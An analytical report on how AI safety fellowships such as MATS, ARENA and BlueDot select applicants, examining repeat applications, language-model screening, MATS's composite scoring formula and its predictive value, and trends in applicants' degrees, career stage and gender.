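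Repeat applications also make MATS look more selective than it is for someone willing to try again. MATS admitted about 480 people in the five rounds from 6.0 to 10.0, which is 7% of the applications but nearly 9% of an estimated 5,500 applicants. Moving from two rounds a year to three will probably widen this gap, because people will have more chances to apply each year. MATS's annual total of applications could therefore rise even if no one new applies.

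MATS's published totals don't exactly match its cohort sizes. MATS reported 446 fellows over four years in its call for the Summer 2026 round, and 527 alumni in its call for the next round. The difference is 81, but the one cohort that finished between the two calls had 87 fellows. A few of them may have already taken part in an earlier round, or left before the end.

The overlap between programs is probably larger, though nobody can calculate it from the separate totals. Someone who follows MATS's advice to do SPAR or ARENA before applying enters at least two applicant pools. BlueDot Impact presents its technical course as preparation for eight programs, including MATS, ARENA, LASR, Astra and Anthropic Fellows. People also apply to competing programs at the same time. Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley AI safety office Constellation, ran in the same winter as MATS 5.0, and MATS quotes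 a scholar who would have chosen Astra if MATS had not existed.

Admissions can overlap in the same way. Someone who receives offers from both MATS and Astra is counted in both programs' offers but can take only one place. The program they decline may then offer that place to someone else. If that person accepts, adding the programs' offers gives three, although only two people joined.

Even an exact count of applicants would not measure the size of the field, because most established researchers have no reason to apply for a training fellowship and most applicants are still trying to enter the field. MATS received 429 applications in Winter 2023–24, close to its estimate of about 500 technical AI safety researchers, but the applicants and the researchers were largely different people. By Summer 2026, the applicant pool for a single MATS round was more than four times that earlier estimate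 of the field.

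## How selection changes who is in the cohort

Under its older process, MATS chose the mentors first, gave each of them a number of places, and let them pick from the people who had applied to them. Most mentors set their own demanding questions or tasks. For Winter 2023–24, David "davidad" Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance. Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about 10 hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

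### When mentors chose from their own applicants

Mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants that winter. A low rate could mean that a mentor was strict or popular, because a mentor with one place and 38 applicants has a rate of 2.6% however good the applicants are. Staff defended the difficult process by saying they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant".

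MATS also paid a testing company, CodeSignal, to assess applicants' programming for mentors who ran experiments on AI models. Of the scholars admitted, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. But MATS could afford to test only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, and mentors chose who would take the test after reading the applications. The 15% is therefore presumably the share among applicants whom mentors already found promising, and the share among all applicants may have been lower. Some applicants with perfect scores weren't admitted. One mentor rejected such an applicant, accepted scholars with lower scores, and later told MATS that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

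Places at MATS belonged to mentors, so its choice of mentors largely determined which skills and interests it would admit. In Winter 2023–24, 52% of scholars' final presentations were about interpretability, and staff decided to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability in the next round. MATS had also focused on technical research rather than governance, so talented policy researchers had almost no suitable mentors to apply to.

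For Winter 2024–25, MATS added a selection step in which 12 advisers from AI safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and funders rated the 87 researchers who wanted to be mentors. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It accepted a smaller share of the interpretability researchers than of those working on evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) or on oversight and control. Choosing mentors this way changes the odds for hundreds of applicants before any mentor has read an application.

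### The 10.0 process, step by step

For the 10.0 cohort, in summer 2026, MATS scored applications centrally before streams chose from them. It had tried some central review in earlier rounds but had not depended on it. MATS found no dramatic change in admission rates by gender after the switch.

The 2,203 applicants first described their background, experience and motivation. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and 1,991 passed.

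The language model also produced recommendations for each stream on whether to advance each applicant. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares 9,143 of these recommendations with the streams' decisions. The model had recommended advancing 98% of the applicants whom streams ranked, but also 91% of those they didn't. A recommendation to advance was therefore almost no use on its own, because streams ranked 3.0% of the people recommended to them and 2.8% of all their applicants. A recommendation to reject was more useful, since streams ranked only six of the 803 applicants who received one. These figures exclude the 212 people who failed the first screen, so they can't show whether the model wrongly rejected any of them.

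Language models then graded the remaining applicants' materials against scoring guides. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into the composite score, which decided most of the places in the next stage. This step removed 1,187 people, or 60% of those who had passed the screen, and left 804.

Those 804 went on to stream review. Streams showed some interest in 519 people, for example by inviting them to an interview or a work test, and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people accepted, and 40 of them joined the stream they had listed first. The planned cohort was 120, so people on the waitlist may have filled some of the remaining places.

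The table below gives the same steps for each track. Each percentage is a share of the column before it, and people who chose several tracks appear in several rows.

| Track | Applied | Passed first screen | Reached stream review | Ranked | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 1,592 (95%) | 638 (40%) | 147 (23%) | 107 (73%) |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 402 (90%) | 201 (50%) | 30 (15%) | 17 (57%) |
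| Technical Governance | 373 | 341 (91%) | 157 (46%) | 25 (16%) | 20 (80%) |
| Theory | 687 | 600 (87%) | 229 (38%) | 75 (33%) | 36 (48%) |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 214 (77%) | 69 (32%) | 14 (20%) | 6 (43%) |

Selection shifted the cohort towards empirical research. People who chose the Empirical track were 76% of applicants and 85% of those offered places, while the share for Policy & Strategy fell from 20% to 13% and for Compute Infrastructure from 13% to 5%. Policy & Strategy applicants passed central scoring more often than empirical applicants did, but streams then ranked a smaller share of them. Streams ranked Theory applicants at the highest rate, but fewer than half of those ranked received an offer.

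The number of empirical applicants who reached the streams depends on the definition. The table's figure of 638 is based on the furthest stage recorded for each person. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* counts everyone in the track with a list of streams they had applied to, which gives 791. Under both definitions, streams ranked 147 people, or 23% of 638 and 19% of 791. MATS's studies of the composite score mostly use the 791 figure.

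### How the composite score works

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula for the empirical track:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance depends on how closely an applicant's experience matches the streams they applied to. It is 1.0 for a direct match, 0.85 for an adjacent field and 0.60 for a distant one. The composite runs from 0 to 4.

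A hypothetical applicant has grades of 2 for machine learning engineering and software engineering, and 3 for research skills, mathematics and soft skills. Their technical execution score is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.2. The table shows their composite score twice, once with research experience in a directly relevant field and once with equally good experience in a distant one.

| Part of the score | Direct field | Distant field |
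|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 0.50 × 3 × 1.0 = 1.50 | 0.50 × 3 × 0.60 = 0.90 |
| Technical execution | 0.35 × 2.2 = 0.77 | 0.35 × 2.2 = 0.77 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 |
| Composite | 2.72 | 2.12 |

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports an average composite of 2.46 for empirical applicants who reached the streams and 1.78 for those who didn't. Changing only the field moves this applicant from above 2.46 to well below it. To make up the lost 0.60 through technical execution alone, they would have to raise that score from 2.2 to about 3.9, which means nearly top marks in all three technical skills if grades stop at 4.

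The discount may be reasonable, since a fellowship of about 12 weeks leaves little time to learn a new field. But it is in tension with MATS's wish to find overlooked talent. In its call for the Winter 2027 round, MATS welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential. Under the 10.0 formula, many of these researchers would have needed better grades than applicants from nearby fields to reach the same score.

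MATS tried other values for the adjacent and distant multipliers and found that none predicted streams' decisions noticeably better. That test included only people who had reached the streams, so it could not detect whether the discount had kept out someone a mentor would have wanted.

According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the formulas for the policy and governance tracks replaced technical execution with analytical communication and applied two relevance multipliers to research skills, one for policy and one for technical work.

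### How well the score predicts whom streams rank

MATS judges the composite by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unranked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. MATS reports an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.68 for the 791 who reached the streams.

Screening before stream review accounts for much of the first figure. Of the 1,536 empirical applicants whom no stream ranked, 892 never reached the streams, mostly because their scores were too low. The two published AUCs imply that ranked applicants outscored these 892 people about 93% of the time. Even random scores would have given an AUC of about 0.79 for the whole pool if MATS had sent the 791 highest-scoring applicants to the streams and the streams had chosen among them without seeing the scores.

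The AUC of 0.68 is a fairer test but still imperfect. Removing most of the low scorers leaves less variation to predict from, which tends to lower the AUC. Reviewers may also have seen the composite, since MATS proposes giving them a more specialised score "next to" it, and if it influenced them, that would raise the AUC. MATS reports AUCs of 0.71 for Policy & Strategy and 0.75 for Technical Governance, but these cover everyone who applied to each track, so the gate inflates them too.

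The exact weights seem to matter little. MATS staff chose them by judgement, and MATS later calculated which weights would best match the streams' decisions. The weight on research skills rose from 0.50 to 0.57, the weight on mathematics rose from 0.07 to 0.23, and the weight on machine learning engineering fell from 0.175 to zero. The new weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, even on the data used to choose them. Weighting all five skills equally did as well as the official formula. The comparison left out everyone with a missing grade, including 82 of the 147 ranked applicants.

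#### Low scorers whom streams wanted

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that streams almost never rank applicants with low composite scores, even among those who reach a stream. It recommends a cut-off around the 30th to 40th percentile of that group. The front page of the selection analysis lists the conclusion among its most robust findings, but the table published with it contradicts it. The table divides 575 applicants into tenths by score. Streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of applicants in the four lowest tenths, compared with 38% in the highest. Those four tenths contained 33 of the 130 ranked applicants, so a cut-off at the 40th percentile would have removed a quarter of the people mentors wanted.

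Some of these low scorers reached the streams by other routes. MATS added 133 people whom the language model had recommended to particular streams, and 14 with coding scores in the top tenth. Applicants could also qualify through a second track. Streams ranked five of the 14 added for their coding scores (36%), compared with 19% of everyone who reached the streams, but with so few people the difference could easily be luck. MATS concludes that the coding route clearly added value, because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers it counts as having come in normally. This comparison group probably got in through another track, since its average composite was 0.06, far below the 1.78 of applicants who were turned away.

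Neel Nanda's trainees are another exception. Nanda ran a separate selection process, and 23 of the trainees also went through the central one. Streams ranked five of the nine who passed the central scoring (56%) and eight of the 14 who failed it (57%). In the call for the previous round, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem and write up what they found. Nanda reported that five of eight scholars in MATS 8.0 had started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. A long work sample may reveal ability that an applicant's record doesn't, but it requires far more work from everyone who applies. Nanda may also have done much of the ranking after getting to know the trainees, in which case other streams might have ranked them differently.

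#### Different streams want different skills

One formula has to work for mentors who disagree about what makes a good applicant. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical streams by research area and estimates how each skill affected an applicant's chance of being on a stream's list, with the other skills held constant. A positive number means that applicants with a higher grade in that skill were more likely to be on the list.

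| Research area | Ranked, of those who applied | Research skills | Machine learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 41 of 604 | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 60 of 699 | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight | 59 of 627 | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

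Interpretability streams favoured mathematicians, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineers with good soft skills. Replacing some interpretability mentors with control mentors would therefore change the skills in the cohort even if the same people applied. MATS writes that control and oversight streams counted mathematics strongly against applicants, but the table shows a small positive effect. Machine learning engineering has a positive weight in all three areas, so its zero weight in the combined analysis doesn't mean mentors are indifferent to it.

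Individual streams varied even more. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the order in which each stream listed its applicants with the order of their composites. The correlations, which can run from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones, ranged from −0.60 to +0.88. Many of these lists are very short, though, and a random ordering of just five people gives a correlation of −0.60 or lower about one time in six.

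A test of "research taste", in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction, measured something that the composite did not. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.63 for the test and 0.62 for the composite among the 393 people who took the test, with almost no correlation between the two scores. Streams ranked 47% of those graded "exceeds expectations" and 12% of those graded "below expectations". MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools on the test. Streams ranked only three of them, although their average score matched that of the top grade.

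### What predicts mentors' later evaluations

A stream's ranking shows only which applicants mentors wanted. For earlier cohorts, MATS can also compare applications with mentors' evaluations from during the program, which rated fellows on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims.

A coding test helped decide who got into three MATS cohorts, but admitted applicants with higher scores did not get better evaluations from their mentors. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that scores predicted admission to cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Among those admitted, the correlations between scores and mentors' evaluations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

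Programming ability may still help fellows. Mentors evaluated only the people who got in, and applicants with weak coding scores may have needed exceptional strengths elsewhere to be admitted. Those strengths could hide a real benefit of programming skill or even make it look harmful. The selection analysis recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, but MATS's later description of the Winter 2027 process still includes a coding assessment for some empirical applicants, now alongside one for research taste.

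Combining several application features predicted mentors' evaluations somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses coding scores, education and experience, plus central reviewers' scores for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. Together these explained 8% of the variation in mentors' evaluations in 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. MATS's summary wrongly gives less than 25% for every cohort. The correct figures probably still overstate the real predictive power, because MATS built and tested each model on the same 55 to 67 fellows.

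The change to automated grading may have reduced accuracy to some extent. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* used a language model to sort earlier fellows' experience into "familiar", "applied" and "expert", as in 10.0. The number of items in each category explained about 5% of the variation in evaluations, while reviewers' scores on research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation explained about 17%. MATS warns that the comparison is unfair to the 10.0 method, which also turned this information into detailed skill grades. No one had applied the full method to earlier fellows.

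The only outside check on the composite is a five-hour research engineering test set by a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of +0.05 between the two scores among 87 people. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.17 to +0.26. All 87 had also passed several rounds of selection and had similar composites, which could hide a stronger correlation in the full applicant pool.

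Mentor evaluations may not show whether a change in selection produced better fellows. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the four ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to rate everything about them highly. Mentors also chose the fellows they rate, and may be inclined to think they chose well. Average evaluations stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6.0 to 9.0, which MATS takes as a sign that partly central review did not visibly improve the fellows. But the average could also stay flat while fellows improved, if mentors grade against their own expectations.

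Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization did much better with the MATS 10.0 streams. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, mentors gave 9.0 fellows with such a referee an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. But knowing about the referee did not improve predictions made from central reviewers' scores. The 10.0 streams also ranked applicants with an academic referee in AI more often than the rest, but 9.0 fellows with such a referee averaged 7.18 from their mentors, compared with 7.67 for the others.

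### Why returning applicants do better

In MATS 10.0, 15.2% of returning applicants were ranked, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants still had an advantage after reaching the streams. Among empirical applicants at that stage, streams ranked 25.9% of the 278 returning applicants and 14.6% of the 513 first-timers. MATS concludes that returning applicants' advantage comes mostly from clearing the earlier stages, and that streams don't view the two groups very differently.

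In the empirical track, at least, the streams' own decisions contributed slightly more to the gap between returning and first-time applicants than the earlier stages did. About 49% of all returning applicants reached the streams as empirical applicants, compared with 31% of first-timers, so they were 1.6 times as likely to get that far. Streams were then 1.8 times as likely to rank a returning applicant as a first-timer.

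Returning applicants may do better because they know how to fill in the form. This could help explain their higher average composite in the full pool, 1.93 compared with 1.51. The explanation is less convincing at the stream stage, where streams could interview applicants and set work tests. The averages by then were 2.51 and 2.44, too close to explain much of the gap in ranking rates, so streams seem to have responded to something the composite missed.

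That could have been personal contact. Nanda encourages unsuccessful trainees to try again, and five of those in MATS 8.0 found other mentors through the training. But Nanda's trainees are too few to explain the result in MATS 10.0. Even if all 13 trainees whom streams ranked were returning applicants, leaving them out would lower the returning group's rate only from 25.9% to about 22%. Other returning applicants may have met mentors elsewhere or gained a referee in the field. MATS hasn't published a comparison of returning and first-time applicants with similar referees, which would test this.

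The remaining explanations are that people improve between attempts and that stronger candidates are more likely to try again, and both fit the figures. A rejected applicant who spends a year on research should have a better case the next time, and someone who narrowly missed a place has more reason to reapply than someone who failed the first screen. The 10.0 form asked only whether people had applied before. MATS recommends also recording which round they applied to and whether a stream ranked them then, so that it can compare the same person's grades over time. Without that comparison, the 15.2% does not show that a typical rejected applicant will more than double their chances by applying again.

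### BlueDot's ratings in 2024

BlueDot had a similar problem with its March 2024 alignment course. Staff rated applications from "strong no" to "strong yes", and Jones later compared the ratings with three outcomes.

| Outcome | Rated "strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by their facilitator | 11% | 5% |
| High-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

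Only the difference in facilitators' recommendations was statistically significant. If the ratings had no predictive value, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, but the chance of at least one such result across three independent outcomes would be about 12%. Facilitators also varied in how readily they recommended people.

Jones suggested that two effects had cancelled each other out. People with a "strong yes" were often keener to work in AI safety, but many had senior jobs and less time for the course. Some saw no need for a project because they were already doing similar work. If so, BlueDot may have identified promising people in its ratings but then overlooked them in how it measured success.

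Jones saw another sign that the ratings had some value. People rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its "strong participants". Like the high AUC for MATS's whole pool, this result is partly an artifact of the method. Jones counted everyone rated "strong yes" as a strong participant, whatever they did on the course, so people with other ratings would make up a smaller share of that group even if the ratings predicted nothing.

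For the next round, Jones planned to consider writing quality when deciding on borderline applicants, because strong participants had written clear applications. Clear writing was also one of the criteria for a high-quality project, which would partly explain this. Jones also looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them, since they now seemed to be working in AI safety or seriously trying to. Accepting them would have meant turning others away, because the number of facilitators limited places on the course.

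## Degrees, career stage and prior field

From Summer 2024 to Winter 2026, MATS applicants became more highly educated. MATS gives the shares below for completed applications. The last column is the total for each row.

| Cohort | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0, Summer 2024 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7.0, Winter 2024–25 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
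| 8.0, Summer 2025 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0, Winter 2026 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10.0, Summer 2026 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The bachelor's share fell because more people with higher degrees applied. Applications rose by 270 between summer 2024 and summer 2025. The number of applicants at bachelor's level stayed at about 520, while the number at master's level rose by about 100 and at doctoral level by about 155.

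### The missing quarter of the 10.0 pool

The 10.0 row omits about 550 people who left their answers blank. The doctoral share would be 33% if all of them were at doctoral level and 8% if none were.

Leaving the blanks out of the total gives 47% bachelor's, 43% master's and 11% doctoral. This correction would be right if people at every level were equally likely to be missing, but it would also mean that the bachelor's share rose 12 points in one round after falling in each of the previous three. It seems more likely that doctoral applicants were missing more often than others. As a share of the whole pool, bachelor's applicants stayed at 35%, while master's applicants fell by 4 points and doctoral applicants by 20.

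MATS doesn't explain the gap. Its enrollment data for 10.0 came from an explicit question about whether applicants were currently studying, so the form may also have changed how doctoral students described their education, or the analysis may have missed a newly worded answer.

MATS's summary is mistaken about the doctoral share as well as the bachelor's share. MATS writes that the doctoral share "has shrunk modestly", but it rose for three rounds and then apparently collapsed. MATS attributes the supposed trend to a broader applicant base, and advises that scoring guides designed for 10.0 should still suit the next round because the pool is changing slowly. The table can't support that advice because a quarter of the pool is missing from it.

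### Having a doctorate and studying for one

It is unclear whether "doctoral" in the applicant table includes current doctoral students. Including them makes a large difference in the figures for two earlier cohorts of admitted scholars. The first four rows below group scholars by the highest level they had reached or were studying for.

| | Summer 2023 (60 scholars) | Winter 2023–24 (63 scholars) |
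|---|---|---|
| No college | counted with bachelor's | 3% |
| Bachelor's level | 37% | 38% |
| Master's level | 40% | 30% |
| Doctoral level | 23% | 28% |
| Already had a PhD | 13% | 10% |
| Studying for any degree | 30% | 48% |

The share of participants at doctoral level rose from the summer cohort to the winter cohort because the winter cohort had more doctoral students. The share who already had a PhD fell from 13% (eight people) to 10% (six people), a difference of only two people.

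MATS gives the 10% figure in the opening summary of its winter retrospective and the 28% figure further down. Comparing the summary figure for one cohort with the main-text figure for another could suggest a large change that never happened. According to the summary, 17% of the winter scholars had a master's degree as their highest level of education. If that figure excludes people still studying, the cohort had about 12 doctoral students, eight master's students and ten undergraduates.

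The applicant table starts with round 6.0 and the table of admitted scholars ends with 5.0, so these figures can't show whether MATS favours people with higher degrees. The doctoral share was 28% among scholars in 5.0 and 20% among applicants to 6.0, but the applicant pool may have changed between rounds, and MATS may have defined the category differently.

MATS reports that in its 2024 alumni survey, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. Some of these alumni had probably finished a degree since leaving the program, so the survey doesn't show which degrees they held when they entered.

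A higher degree is also a poor guide to how well a fellow will do. When MATS compared applications with mentors' ratings in the 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 cohorts, no feature, including education, strongly predicted the ratings in all three. MATS considers an applicant's publication record the most consistent signal. As with the coding test, though, mentors rated only the people who got in, so education could matter more among all applicants.

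### ARENA's shift towards academics

ARENA publishes counts of people, which are easier to check than percentages. The table combines its reports on ARENA 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0. The degree rows include people still studying.

| | 6.0, September 2025 | 7.0, January 2026 | 8.0, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| **Highest degree, held or in progress** | | | |
| Doctorate | 7 | 7 | 12 |
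| Master's | not given | 12 | 8 |
| Bachelor's | not given | 9 | 6 |
| **Occupation on joining** | | | |
| Software engineers | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Doctoral students | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Other full-time students | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| AI safety work or fellowships | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Everyone else | 9 | 7 | 7 |

ARENA's counts for 7.0 contain small errors. The degrees add up to 28 people and the occupations to 30, although the round had 29 participants. For 6.0 and 7.0, ARENA counted people who had recently finished a doctorate as doctoral students.

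ARENA called 8.0 its most academically senior cohort to date. The doctoral share rose from 24% in 7.0 to 46%, a difference of only five people. ARENA recruited through much the same channels for both rounds and gives no degree figures for applicants, so the change could reflect either who applied or whom ARENA chose. For 4.0, ARENA reported that four of 33 participants had a PhD-level qualification or higher and ten had spent more than four years as software engineers at top companies. The count of four may exclude people who were still studying for a doctorate.

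How far the number of software engineers fell depends partly on the definition. It dropped from seven in 7.0 to one in 8.0 when counted by current occupation, and from seven to four when counted by experience. The 8.0 counts differ because some people had worked as engineers for more than a year but were doing something else by the time they joined.

ARENA 8.0, the more academic cohort, was less confident about machine learning than the two cohorts before it. Before the program, participants in ARENA 6.0 rated their grasp of neural network fundamentals at an average of 6.8 out of 10, compared with 6.2 in ARENA 7.0 and 5.7 in ARENA 8.0. Average ratings for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, fell from 5.1 to 4.9 to 4.3 across the same three cohorts. ARENA thinks that doctoral researchers from outside AI safety were especially conscious of how much they had to learn. They may also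 have known less, since ARENA lists epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics among the areas of expertise in 8.0. The number of doctorates in a cohort is therefore a poor measure of its technical preparation unless the subjects are also reported.

### What fields people come from

Data on subject of study is much harder to find than data on degree level. MATS must have some, because its 10.0 scoring gave less credit for research experience in distant fields, but its overview of the selection analysis includes no breakdown by field.

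The research tracks that MATS applicants choose are a poor substitute for data on their prior fields, because they only show what kind of research someone wants to do. A physicist and a web developer who wanted to run experiments on language models would both have chosen the Empirical track.

Programs name their preferred fields in calls for applications. For its 8.0 round, MATS wanted people with experience in technical research, generally at a postgraduate level, in areas such as machine learning, computer science, mathematics, physics or neuroscience, or with experience in policy research. For an earlier round, it told applicants that some mentors would accept engineering experience in place of research experience.

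SPAR, which is part-time and remote, is open to a wider range of applicants. For its spring 2026 round of more than 130 projects, it invited undergraduates, graduate students and professionals to apply. It listed biology and cybersecurity among the technical backgrounds that mentors often look for, and law, economics and international relations among the policy ones. It requires no research experience and says that many successful applicants have had none. Neither list shows how many people from each field applied or got in.

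Programs also describe their members in general terms. MATS says that its scholars include engineers and technical leads from industry, undergraduates, doctoral students and senior policymakers. The fellows in GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* came from "a variety of disciplines", and some chose projects in subjects that were new to them. These descriptions show the range of backgrounds but not how many members have each one.

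Individual biographies are more informative. One fellow in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* has a medical degree and a PhD in computational neuroscience, and most recently practised internal medicine. Another was completing a master's in computer science and had worked as a software engineer at Amazon. Anyone counting fields from biographies would need to include every fellow and have a rule for people like the first, who could count under medicine, neuroscience or both. *Alumni outcomes* says that ERA has supported more than 200 fellows but profiles only one at length, a graduate in public affairs who had worked on climate and AI policy.

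The clearest figures on earlier training come from ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week online summer course that the Center for AI Safety ran in 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside, who managed the course, reported that 48% of the 63 graduates had already taken an online machine learning course, 34% had taken a university course in machine learning or deep learning, and 26% had done machine learning in a job. These groups can overlap, so the share with any such experience could be from 48% to 100%.

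Woodside found no significant link between graduates' grades and whether they had taken an online machine learning course or advanced college mathematics. Neither factor significantly predicted dropping out, so there is no clear evidence that the 41 students who left were less prepared. The analysis covered just over 100 students in total, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### What MATS scholars would otherwise have done

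MATS has asked scholars what they would probably have done without the program, which gives some idea of the work they were leaving. In Summer 2023, 50% said independent research, 46% said learning new skills on their own and 41% said working at a technology company. Scholars could choose more than one answer.

In Winter 2023–24, 24% of respondents said they would otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. Another 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor, and 13% would have taken classes.

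The two questions were different, which may partly explain why the share choosing a technology company apparently halved. The winter retrospective's summary says that scholars could give several answers, but its main text says that MATS told them to "pick the category that best describes" their most likely alternative. The main text is probably right, since the four most common answers add up to only 71%. Some of the 41% in summer may have seen a technology job as one possibility among several, and might have picked something else if MATS had allowed only one answer.

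These answers are an imperfect guide to field of training. Someone at a technology company may have studied physics, mathematics or computer science, and people from any of those fields can do independent research. One Summer 2023 scholar would have been writing a doctoral thesis in pure mathematics, a field that none of the three most common answers would show.

The answers also depend on whether someone is a student. Of the eight winter scholars who would have done alignment research with a mentor, four were undergraduates and three were graduate students. In summer, ten of the 13 who would have done mentored research were students. Universities give students access to supervisors, so this answer may depend more on whether people were at a university than on what they had studied.

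Scholars may also have misjudged their alternatives. One winter scholar thought they would otherwise have taken a research engineering job at an AI lab but added that "this may not have been realistic". In Summer 2023, 17 of the 60 scholars answered an optional question about how useful their alternative would have been. Nine thought they would have spent the summer "somewhat less usefully" without MATS, and eight said "much less usefully". People who were pleased with the program may have been more willing to answer.

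### Career stage on BlueDot's course

BlueDot compared participants in its March 2024 alignment course by career stage. Jones found that doctoral students were the most likely to produce a high-quality project, at 27%, about twice the overall rate. Postdocs and professors were the least likely, at 6%.

Jones was surprised that doctoral students did so much better than postdocs and professors. Doctoral students are used to research projects and may have more flexible schedules, while postdocs and professors may have had less time for a project or less need of one. The gap may also be partly luck. Jones doesn't give the size of each group, but the percentages would fit three of 11 doctoral students and one of 16 postdocs and professors. If the groups were that small and equally likely to succeed, doctoral students would still be at least that far ahead about 17% of the time.

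Professionals were the most reliable at turning up.

| Career stage | Sessions attended, on average | Leaving out people who never attended | Absences, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.6 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| High-school students | 4.5 | not given | 3.4 |

The first two columns imply that about 11% of professionals and 22% of undergraduates never attended a session. Leaving them out roughly halves the gap between the two groups, from 1.7 sessions to 0.9, so much of the undergraduates' lower attendance came from people who never started. The absence figures are less useful, because BlueDot counted a missed session as an absence even if the participant made it up with another group.

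Jones thought professionals had steadier schedules than undergraduates, whose timetables changed from week to week. Professionals who sign up for an online course may also be unusually serious about it. Undergraduates made a disproportionate number of requests to switch sessions, which created extra work for staff. BlueDot had seen similar problems with undergraduates on its pandemics course.

The few high-school students BlueDot admitted did badly, even though it had set a very high bar for them and tried to select for commitment. BlueDot put them in groups with undergraduates, whose attendance was also poor. A couple of the high-school students did well and submitted reasonable projects.

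Young people have done better in other settings. Current undergraduates performed exceptionally well in selection for ARENA 6.0, which accepted four, up from one in the previous round. ARENA felt "vindicated" in accepting them after seeing how they did. Its boot camp is full-time and in person, so participants don't have to fit it around lectures as they would an online course.

Half the graduates of ML Safety Scholars were in their first or second year of university in the autumn after the course. The 18% in their first year, about 11 people, had probably just left high school when they took it. The course was meant to fill 30 to 40 hours a week, and most graduates said they wouldn't have taken part without the stipend it paid. About 40% of all the students dropped out, and Woodside doesn't give their ages, so the figures don't show whether the youngest were less likely to finish.

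BlueDot's staff had already leaned slightly towards professionals and away from high-school students when choosing participants. For the next round, Jones planned to start prioritising doctoral students, while continuing to prioritise professionals and give undergraduates lower priority. High-school applicants would probably have to answer extra questions or commit to the course more explicitly, although Jones accepted that this might exclude some good participants. Jones also planned to be stricter about removing people who missed many sessions without good cause.

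These priorities would make later cohorts more senior even if the same kinds of people applied. They would also tend to raise average attendance without any improvement in the course.

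## Gender and race

MATS has published gender counts for four rounds of applicants, from 7.0 (winter 2024–25) to 10.0 (summer 2026). The table below uses the counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*. "Passed" means an applicant met what MATS calls the mentors' bar, roughly the standard at which a mentor would be willing to take them.

| Cohort | Men who passed | Women who passed | Non-binary people who passed |
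|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 31 of 377 (8.2%) | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | 2 of 14 (14.3%) |
| 8.0 | 42 of 597 (7.0%) | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | 2 of 20 (10.0%) |
| 9.0 | 45 of 484 (9.3%) | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | 2 of 11 (18.2%) |
| 10.0 | 76 of 918 (8.3%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | 1 of 25 (4.0%) |
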